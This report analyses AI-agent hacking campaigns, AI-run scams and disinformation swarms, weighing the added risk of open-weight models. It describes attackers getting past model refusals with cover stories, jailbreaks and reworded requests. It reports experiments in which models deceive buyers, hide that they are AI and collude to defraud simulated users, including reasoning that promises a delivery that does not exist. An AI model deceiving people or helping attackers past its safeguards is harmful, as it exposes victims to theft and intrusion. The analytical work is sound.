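| Vapor Panda | Mostly DeepSeek (open-weight), plus an unidentified model | ARTEX teams of unknown size | Targets and instructions at key points | More than 200 targets, nine confirmed victims | CrowdStrike | China-linked group, no outside confirmation cited |
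| Storm-0940 | Not identified | ARTEX teams of unknown size | Few details known | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 tenants, most targeting failed | Microsoft | China-aligned group, partly from matching addresses |
| Educational institutions | Not identified | At least one | First break-in and goals | Administrator accounts in three to four days | Kaspersky | Chinese speaker, no known group |
| Ransomware affiliates | Not identified | 133 sessions | Every step | An estimated 62 targets | SOCRadar | Russian speaker with links to two groups |
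| Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) through Claude Code | Unknown | Unknown | Attacks on government and financial systems | Deepwatch | Suspected Chinese state, high confidence |

Investigators identified an open-weight model in five of the ten campaigns. Two used closed models, and the models in the other three are unknown. The sample is too small and uneven to estimate how often attackers in general use open-weight models.

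Attackers who used an open-weight model did not necessarily run it themselves, because DeepSeek and other hosts sell access to DeepSeek's models. CrowdStrike called Vapor Panda's second model "another commercial LLM", so the group may have bought access to DeepSeek too. LameHug certainly used a hosted model. If the others did as well, a company had some opportunity to screen their requests or close their accounts, even if it did little of either.

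None of these findings involves an unrestricted copy of a model. The ransomware affiliates and the attacker in Addis Ababa responded to refusals by making up cover stories, which worked well enough that they had little reason to look for an altered model.

### How much of this is a swarm

The published evidence doesn't show how many agents any of the ARTEX campaigns used. Investigators count what they can see, such as targets, messages, tokens and sign-in attempts, but they can't work out the number of agents from these counts. One agent can attack 460 systems in turn, and a thousand sessions (conversations with a model) could belong to one agent that somebody restarts every time.

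Vapor Panda is the clearest example of a swarm. Its planners and workers shared their findings, switched routes when one failed, and worked on several organisations at once. Storm-0940's attacks and those on the Korean banks used the same harness, so they probably involved some of the same coordination. But a large part of Storm-0940's volume came from repeated logins, which criminals automated long before language models existed.

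There is more evidence that the ransomware affiliates and the attacker in Addis Ababa ran many separate jobs than that their agents worked together. These campaigns could still grow by adding jobs, but one agent's discovery wouldn't help the others unless the operator or the harness passed it on.

People were behind all ten campaigns, whereas in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after a target nobody had given them. The amount of supervision varied widely. The ransomware operator checked every step, Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at key points, and the attacker in the Unit 42 case sent one message. The campaign with the least supervision had a very low success rate, but the lack of supervision may not be the reason, because the targets, the harnesses and perhaps the models also differed. Vapor Panda's operator also provided stolen keys, which the agent in the Unit 42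 case did not have.

People mostly kept the decisions that depended on knowledge from outside the network. They knew which ministries mattered, what an earlier leak contained and which security product to avoid. Agents could take over some of these decisions if the operator gave them the same information. Choosing whom to attack and what to do with the stolen data depends on the operator's goals.

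### Why private use is hard to detect

Most of the ways investigators learned about these models would not work against a careful group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

Anthropic found the 2025 operation in its own records. A developer has no such records for downloaded copies of its model, so DeepSeek would have records of Vapor Panda's requests only if the group used DeepSeek's own service.

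Victims' logs contain less evidence of which model was used. They record commands, connections and failed logins, and a command looks the same whether Claude, DeepSeek or a person wrote it. In the attacks on educational institutions, the model ran on the attackers' server, and the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. The speed of the commands may suggest an agent, and a harness may leave its name in files, as ARTEX does, but neither identifies the model.

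The remaining source of evidence is the attackers' own mistakes. Vapor Panda and the ransomware affiliates both exposed their control servers. In the Korean case, CrowdStrike found the personal details while examining the attacker's coding-tool sessions and servers, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). The attacker in Addis Ababa worked on other people's computers, and one of the owners noticed. Someone who hijacks an exposed model server also risks being noticed by its owner.

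An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose attackers run 50 campaigns on closed models and 50 on private copies of open-weight models. If investigators identify the model in 40% of the closed-model campaigns and 10% of the open-weight ones, they will trace 20 campaigns to closed models and 5 to open-weight models. Closed models will then make up 80% of the cases in which the model is known, although attackers used them in only half of all campaigns.

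The known cases should therefore overrepresent closed models. The table has more open-weight cases than closed ones, but that doesn't rule out this bias. Several of the open-weight cases came to light during a few weeks in autumn 2026, when a popular Chinese harness was spreading among Chinese-speaking attackers, who could be expected to choose Chinese models. Investigators may also know more about hosted copies of open-weight models than about private ones.

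Cases discovered through attackers' mistakes also over-represent careless attackers. People who leave their servers open may be worse at breaking into networks, in which case the known campaigns understate what agents can do for more skilled attackers. But spectacular campaigns attract more investigators and press than failed ones, which biases the known cases toward overstating what agents can do.

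Attackers may be using private copies even though no case has been confirmed. If Vapor Panda had kept its control server closed, CrowdStrike might still have found ARTEX on the victims' networks, but it probably would not have known that the group was using DeepSeek for most of the work.

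## Fraud and manipulation by coordinated agents

Fraud takes much less technical skill than breaking into a network, because a scammer doesn't need an exploit if the victim will send the money or hand over the password. It mainly takes time, since someone has to talk to many people, most of whom never pay. Some criminal groups force people to do this work. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers have had to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

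A language model could do much of this talking, and it doesn't have to be one of the best. Models that would get stuck early in a cyber range can still hold a friendly conversation in several languages.

### The stages of a long scam

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance online and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level workers who had been trafficked, and 30 held more senior or specialised jobs.

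The scam begins when workers message strangers through dating profiles or "wrong number" texts, ask about their jobs and families, and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They message each remaining victim daily for weeks or months, until the victim trusts them. A senior colleague then takes over and asks the victim to invest. The victim sees false profits on a fake trading site, and may be allowed to withdraw a little money, before the scammers start pressing them to invest more.

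After the victim pays, the group has to move the money without losing it to the police or a bank. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes how scammers use mule accounts, which belong to people recruited through job offers or romance scams. These people often don't know what they are part of. Scammers can use a model to write the job offers, but they still need a person to own each account.

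In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contacting victims and building trust with them. Agents could take over this work more easily than the rest of the operation because it is mainly scripted text. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies. Some groups were testing whether one worker could use a model to chat with several victims at once.

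Nobody reported a model running the whole trust stage alone. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. They also said that groups left the final request to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well a model could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both closed models. Its harness added typos, split long messages and delayed responses to make the replies seem natural.

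On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partner with 18%, a difference of about six people. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the agent might not have outperformed an experienced scammer. The two partners also recommended different apps. Volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment didn't measure how many strangers would have answered. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Still, a model from early 2025 could evidently build trust at least as well as a newly trained person.

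The closed models' safeguards did little, and a single instruction was enough to stop the models from disclosing that they were AI. Gressel and colleagues then ran three content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught nearly 98% of fake tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. The early stages of romance-baiting contain neither, so a filter that reads one message at a time has little to detect.

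### Which models will run a scam

Squire's experiment used a shorter scam and newer models. Ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture on Facebook Marketplace and asks for a $70 delivery fee, or $35 in advance and the rest on delivery. The instructions contained no jailbreak and never used the word "scam". Each model also played the buyer, at four levels of caution. The buyer paid at least part of the fee in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

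| Model, 120 conversations each | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 1 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Open | 0 | 92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 0 | 89 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 78 |
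| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 |

Open-weight models refused outright in only 10 of 720 conversations. Grok always refused, but the other closed models refused in only 3 of 360. Some models protected the buyer in other ways. Muse often dropped the role to warn the buyer, and Opus usually agreed to take payment on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing.

Open-weight and closed models differed more clearly with the most cautious buyer, who wanted to know who the seller was before paying. All 50 payments from this buyer went to open-weight models. Kimi K3 received 19 of them, often after inventing a name or phone number. Sonnet, Opus and GPT nearly always accepted payment on delivery instead.

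These figures measure how readily the models ran the scam, not how many people would fall for it. The buyers' instructions described them as wanting the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. Because the same model played both buyer and seller, a high payment rate could mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

In 133 conversations, the model acting as seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. In one of them, Sonnet's reasoning included "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture to deliver.

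Models give less help when the questions are more obviously about crime. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models a series of 12 questions about romance scams, identity theft or impersonating a chief executive. They found that 5.6% of the responses contained material a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% for the two unrestricted copies in the test. One of these copies, based on a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, gave the most usable answers when the questions came with an innocent explanation, which suggests that a model's restrictions mattered more than its size for this kind of help.

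### Phishing e-mails and phone calls

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested whether six models would write phishing e-mails aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least. The other four, including the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four types of prompt.

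The researchers then sent 268 AI-written e-mails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked on a link. None of the 40 e-mails written by DeepSeek got a click, but at the overall success rate of 4.5% per e-mail, that would happen about 16% of the time by chance, so it isn't good evidence that DeepSeek writes less effective e-mails. The experiment also had no e-mails written by people for comparison, and someone who clicks on a link has not yet lost anything.

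*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written e-mails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those by communications professionals. A criminal can also use a model to write a separate e-mail for each target at almost no cost, adding personal details that make it more believable. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written e-mails less suspicious the more personalised they seemed (correlation −0.49).

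Agents can also make phone calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing persuaded a substantial share of people to reveal sensitive information. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates the computing needs of a similar system that replies in real time in a cloned voice.

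### The recorded scale

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. PPC Land reports that 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

The average loss in these AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. AI may make scams more profitable, but the type of scam could also explain the difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI. AI-related cases made up only about 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to investment scams.

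The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can't report AI use they didn't notice, although others may suspect AI where there was none. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the actual cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have assumed that victims under-report both equally. If so, its estimates add no new evidence about AI's share of the losses.

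Estimates of all fraud, with or without AI, vary widely. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate for 2024 goes up to $195.9 billion, while Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) mentions annual estimates of more than $500 billion. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) puts online scams and related fraud in Britain at about £14.7 billion a year, but doesn't separate out the part that involves AI.

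How much fraud involves open-weight models is unknown, because none of these statistics shows which models the criminals used, and Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely do either. The best evidence, from the interviews with scam workers, points to ChatGPT, a closed model. The workers' managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which would be a reason to avoid a Chinese company's hosted service but not a copy running on the group's own machines.

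### When a small scam breaks even

A scam makes money if the average conversation brings in more than it costs. The delivery scam is a convenient example because Squire measured the model's cost. The other figures below are partly guesses.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per conversation | $0.03 | Measured by Squire for Kimi K3, including the buyer's side |
| Price of a social media profile | $85 | Middle of the $70–100 range from Gressel and colleagues |
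| Conversations before the profile is blocked | 100 | Assumption |
| Response rate (conversations that end in payment) | 5% | Assumption |
| Average loss per victim | $35 | The smaller advance fee in Squire's scam |
| Share left after moving the money | 60% | Assumption |

The profile adds $0.85 to the cost of each conversation, bringing the total to $0.88. Each victim brings in $21 after the cost of moving the money, so the scam breaks even at a response rate of 0.88/21, or about 4.2%. At the assumed rate of 5%, it earns $1.05 per conversation, a profit of 17 cents. At 3%, it would lose 25 cents.

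If a person did the talking instead, spending 15 minutes on each conversation for $2 an hour, the cost would rise to $1.35 and the break-even rate to 6.4%. Under these assumptions, the same scam at a 5% response rate would make money only if the model did the talking.

But the choice of model hardly matters. DeepSeek cost Squire about a tenth of a cent per conversation, yet even a free model would lower the break-even rate only from 4.2% to 4.0%. If the profile lasted for 1,000 conversations instead of 100, the rate would fall to about 0.5%. How quickly platforms block fake profiles therefore affects this scam far more than the price of the AI does.

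Larger scams can absorb much higher costs. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 complaints of online fraud and $17.7 billion in losses, or roughly $39,000 per complaint. At that scale, a few dollars of computing per conversation would rarely decide whether a scam was worthwhile. Cheaper labour could still change whom scammers target. Workers in scam compounds drop people with little money because building trust takes so long, but a group using agents could keep talking to them.

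### Agents that collude

Scammers can also support each other, which the break-even example leaves out because it treats every conversation as separate. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by language models. When the fraudsters used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and could share information and plan in private, they defrauded 41% of the users, compared with 17% without the private channel.

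Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher success rate in private conversations than DeepSeek-R1 (64% against 60%), but defrauded only 17% of the users. DeepSeek-R1's agents posted and commented much more and backed up each other's posts, so more users came across the scams. Reaching many people with what looked like several independent recommendations mattered more than persuading one person at a time.

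Hardly any of the models refused, even though their instructions openly told them to deceive people into sending money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, was the exception and often chose to do nothing.

The percentages depend heavily on the simulated victims. In another test, fraudsters using DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11% of users played by a small Qwen model but 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3. We therefore can't use the experiment to predict how many real people such a group would defraud. The comparison with and without the private channel is more informative because the victims were the same in both cases.

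### Faking public agreement

The same methods could make a political opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) describes how an operator might run thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and style. The swarm would first map online communities and find out what their members believe. The personas would then join, adopt each group's language and gradually express the same view in different words. They would copy whatever got the best response and like each other's posts.

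Coordinated fake personas can mislead people because people learn from each other. If fifty neighbours independently come to distrust an election result, their agreement is informative. Fifty personas directed by one operator provide no more information than the operator alone, but a reader who can't tell the difference will give them too much weight. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they repeated the same text at the same times. Personas that vary their words and schedules could avoid that kind of detection.

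Schroeder and colleagues expect other harms, including mass harassment of journalists and politicians. They also warn that operators could fill the web with false stories so that future models train on them. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), covers the risks for Africa.

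The evidence is stronger for parts of this argument than for the whole. Language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory conversations, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Bengio and colleagues also report that, in experiments, AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing. But none of this shows a swarm changing public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues present the political harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond.

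The best-studied earlier campaign gives a reason to doubt that coordinated agents would sway voters. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to run fake accounts on Twitter. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators are slow and expensive, and that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust.

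AI would make such a campaign cheaper, but more posts wouldn't help much if the same few people saw them. A swarm would have to reach communities that the Russian accounts never did, and nobody has shown that it can. Participants in laboratory studies have also agreed to pay attention, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post. But a swarm could do damage without persuading anyone. If people learn that many accounts are fake, they may stop trusting real ones, so some operators might welcome being caught.

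Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for accounts that act together, judging them by their coordination rather than by whether their posts are true, and to have outsiders audit this work. They also propose optional labels for suspicious posts, ways to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing that person's identity, and an international network of researchers to investigate campaigns. To make swarms less profitable, platforms would pay nothing for views of content that swarms spread.

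They acknowledge that their proposals have problems, since genuine protest movements can look coordinated, identity checks could endanger dissidents, and governments could misuse powers over online speech. But most of these measures would work equally well whether a swarm ran on a closed model or a private copy of an open-weight one, because they act on accounts rather than the model.

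## Whether missing safeguards change the harm

To measure the marginal risk of a release (the harm it adds), researchers would have to compare the attacks that follow it with what the same attackers could have done using closed models, older open-weight models or ordinary hacking tools.

### What to compare

Suppose criminals use a new open-weight model in 100 break-ins. Without it, they would have carried out 60 of them by tricking a closed model into helping and 25 with an older open-weight model or ordinary tools. The other 15 would not have happened. The marginal harm is the damage from those 15, plus any extra damage in the other 85 because the new model worked faster or helped the attackers stay hidden. In a real case, nobody can observe which attacks would have happened without the release, so any estimate depends on what holds attackers back in practice.

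A release's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. GLM-5.2 was already circulating when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so the newer model's marginal risk is only what it adds to the older one. The same release looks much more dangerous when compared with a world that has no capable open-weight models.

Judging the effect of weak refusals requires a different comparison, with a release of the same model whose refusals are hard to remove. Attackers who mainly want privacy benefit from any capable model that runs on a private machine, even if it sometimes refuses. A hosted model that complies when given a cover story may work just as well for attackers who mainly want compliance. Investigators haven't reported an unrestricted copy of a model in any of the best-documented campaigns, so those campaigns are better evidence about the effect of releasing models than about the effect of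 removing refusals.

### Privacy, price and skill

The main reason to expect more harm is that nobody can monitor what a private copy is doing. Joshua Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, attackers had to keep opening fake accounts with the developers of closed models and persuade the models to help. Even when this worked, the developer had logs of their methods and targets, which defenders might later read. Saxe thinks this risk limited attackers' use of agents for months. In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model widely considered good enough for long tasks, and a group could run it on eight high-end Nvidia chips "in a warehouse somewhere".

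Developers' logs have exposed attackers, including the espionage group that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025, but the risk of exposure doesn't deter everyone. Ghosts in the Machine's *200 Targets, 11 Days* (2026) describes the second, unidentified model in the Vapor Panda campaign as subscription-based. If that is right, a group that CrowdStrike links to China sent part of its work through a commercial service that could have kept records.

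Saxe also predicted a black market in access to open-weight models, like those in malware and stolen passwords. Companies soon began selling something similar openly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, links to two that offer access to models with their refusals removed.

Lower prices could add to the harm, mainly by letting attackers try more targets. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the leading American models, but the difference can be much larger. At the prices AISI used, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in one intrusion would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. If all 200 targets had needed that much, which is unlikely, the totals would be about $3,400 and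 $238,000. A state could pay either amount, but a small criminal group might not be able to afford the larger one.

Agents also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) acknowledge in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that ordinary hacking tools did this too. Metasploit, for example, gave many more people access to ready-made exploits. But it offers a fixed collection, and its user has to choose the targets and interpret the results. An agent can choose its own actions and adapt when they fail. Happe and colleagues conclude that agents favour attackers in the short term, though they base this on how the tools differ, not on a count of attacks.

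Writing exploits is the skill most affected. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* explains that this step used to depend most on scarce experts in attacks based on published fixes. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, Claude Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks that each give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Anthropic offered this closed model only to selected organisations. If an open-weight model can do similar work, people Anthropic would have turned away can now do it too.

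Anthropic believes GLM-5.3 has reached that point. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test in which an expert spent less than an hour of one day supervising the model. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

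This conclusion is about what attackers could do. The tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards didn't run any code, so they measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether the attacks would have worked. Anthropic also didn't try to estimate how many extra break-ins would follow.

### What attackers can do without the release

Closed models have safeguards, but attackers often get past them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix these weaknesses, whereas Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works today. The young man who hacked at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 got past their safeguards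 by rewording his requests.

Closed models are also ahead of open-weight ones. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's overall hacking score matches that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone who could get past those models' safeguards could have had similar help half a year before GLM-5.3 came out. This argument is weaker for exploit writing, because the closed model closest to GLM-5.3 in that skill was Mythos Preview, which few people could use.

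Much hacking doesn't require an advanced model. When Happe and colleagues reviewed the misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, they found attackers mostly using AI to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages, and rarely found new kinds of attack. A large number of victims doesn't prove that the attackers used advanced AI. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* that the ransomware group n0n broke into a maritime IT provider and from there reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. A supplier's connections to its customers can give an attacker that reach with or without AI.

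The misuse reports can't cover private copies of open-weight models. This gap weakens Nathan Lambert's point that the public record linked most known AI attacks to closed models. Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, made that point in early October.

### Lambert's prediction

Lambert has long been sceptical of warnings about open weights, but took the warning about an open model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview more seriously than most. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, called this case "more nuanced" than earlier scares because the harms feared from GPT-4 had been largely hypothetical, whereas the weaknesses of computer systems were plain to see.

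On 6 October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, and that the resulting increase in incidents would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. Lambert added that people warning of unprecedented harm from current open models had made a prediction that events could disprove and were "set up to be wrong".

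This is a good way to argue about marginal risk because it commits both sides to an outcome. But when Blanco wrote on 7 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, Z.ai had published the weights only 39 days earlier, and attacks take time to discover. At least one had already begun, since the person who broke into the South Korean banks between late September and early October was using GLM-5.3 alongside DeepSeek's model. The attacker relied mostly on DeepSeek's model, so the case is modest evidence about GLM-5.3, but it shows that an absence of reports after five weeks proves little.

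The predictions also differed from one warning to another. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) later collected several warnings from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had said only that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". A quiet month counts against a prediction of immediate disaster, but not against the claim that attacks will gradually become cheaper and more common.

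### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, a rush of serious software flaws and break-ins became known as Black October. The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The pair, called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet, and some sites shut down their servers as a precaution.

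Two security companies, not attackers, discovered these flaws. Calif and Wiz found them independently with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers had other priorities and nobody could see how to exploit it. AI's main contribution was to turn that theoretical weakness into a working attack.

News of the flaws then leaked before a fix was ready. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. By the time the official update came out on 21 October, attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. They may have used AI to work out an exploit from the leaked information, but a skilled person could have done that too. Some critics thought the danger was overstated, because AI-written exploits often rely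 on conditions that real servers don't meet.

The best evidence of an AI agent in a PHP attack soon became weaker. Unit 42 reported that attackers had reached password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) and login secrets at a European government agency within two hours of breaking in. Each batch of commands printed its results under fixed headings, which Unit 42 took as a sign that an AI model was reading them. The headings are suggestive, but ordinary scripts print them too, and Unit 42 did not name a model. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) later added that Unit 42 had withdrawn its claim that the attackers got in through PHP2Shell. The agency was running a vulnerable PHP application, but Unit 42 couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

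In a separate case, the security company CYFIRMA described a suspected North Korean campaign that used 21 hijacked machines to probe 216 servers for the PHP flaws. The operators worked slowly to avoid setting off alarms. The campaign was mostly preparation for attacks and did not require a swarm of agents.

The other major flaw was in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. It let a stranger run code on a GitLab server without logging in. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, dates the flaw to 2014. Accounts differ on whether an attacker succeeded in using it against the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes the flaw as exploited, while The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)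 describes an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server.

Black October also included incidents that had little in common with these. Le Fil IA lists a version of the AI tool LiteLLM that contained a password stealer, and a break-in at the hosting company Zeabur that affected 321,810 accounts. The Indian company eMudhra, which vouched for the identity of websites, had used trivially weak encryption keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said Claude broke the keys in a single request, but a person with a calculator could also have broken the key of 4.

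| Event in October 2026 | What happened | Evidence of AI use | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Attackers began exploiting the flaws before the official fix | Defenders used AI to find the flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon (closed) |
| European government agency | Attackers reached password hashes and login secrets | Commands that resemble an agent's | Not identified |
| Suspected North Korean scanning | 21 machines probed 216 servers | None known | None known |
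| Alpine Linux's GitLab server | An attempted or successful exploit | None known | None known |
| eMudhra | A researcher broke weak keys | The researcher's own account | Claude (closed) |
| Vapor Panda | Intruders entered at least nine organisations | Transcripts from the attackers' server | Mostly DeepSeek (open-weight) |

Only Vapor Panda's campaign is clearly connected to an open-weight model, and it began on 17 October, before PHP announced its flaws. The group chose DeepSeek even though GLM-5.3, a stronger model for writing exploits, had been available for seven weeks. It used familiar methods and had access to another commercial model, so it could probably have run some version of the campaign without DeepSeek, perhaps at greater cost or against fewer targets. The case therefore fits Lambert's idea of acceleration better than the idea of a new kind of attack.

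Black October doesn't settle the argument about open weights. Closed models helped find the PHP flaws, and the incidents would probably have looked much the same if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. But the incidents show that dangerous flaws are being found faster than maintainers can fix them without rushing. This makes any model that can turn a flaw into an exploit, including an open-weight one, more useful to an attacker.

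On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but added, "I'm nervous about it". Lambert admitted to not being a cybersecurity expert and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. The disruption had so far mostly hit companies running large digital services, but Lambert thought this could change. The revised view is more reasonable but harder to test, because a costly period of disruption could fit both Lambert's expectations and the other side's more careful warnings.

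### Epoch AI and the patch gap

The same day, the research group Epoch AI published what may be the clearest evidence that an open-weight release can let more people carry out a difficult attack. The evidence concerns the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without any further click by the visitor. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

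The model had to do more than read the fix. In one attempt, it used an upcoming fix to gain control over part of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. For the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

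Previously, an attacker needed considerable expertise or special access to a closed model to build such an exploit. The experiment suggests that neither is necessary now. Firefox ships updates every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build could work for about five days before the next one, which is long enough to be useful.

The $1,000 price is somewhat misleading, though, because Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A criminal would also have to prepare, perhaps more cheaply, but could then reuse the set-up for each new version or sell it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing.

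Lambert took the study as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must still get people to visit the page. That is true, but phishing groups persuade people to open web pages every day, so attracting visitors is probably a smaller obstacle to this kind of attack than writing the exploit used to be.

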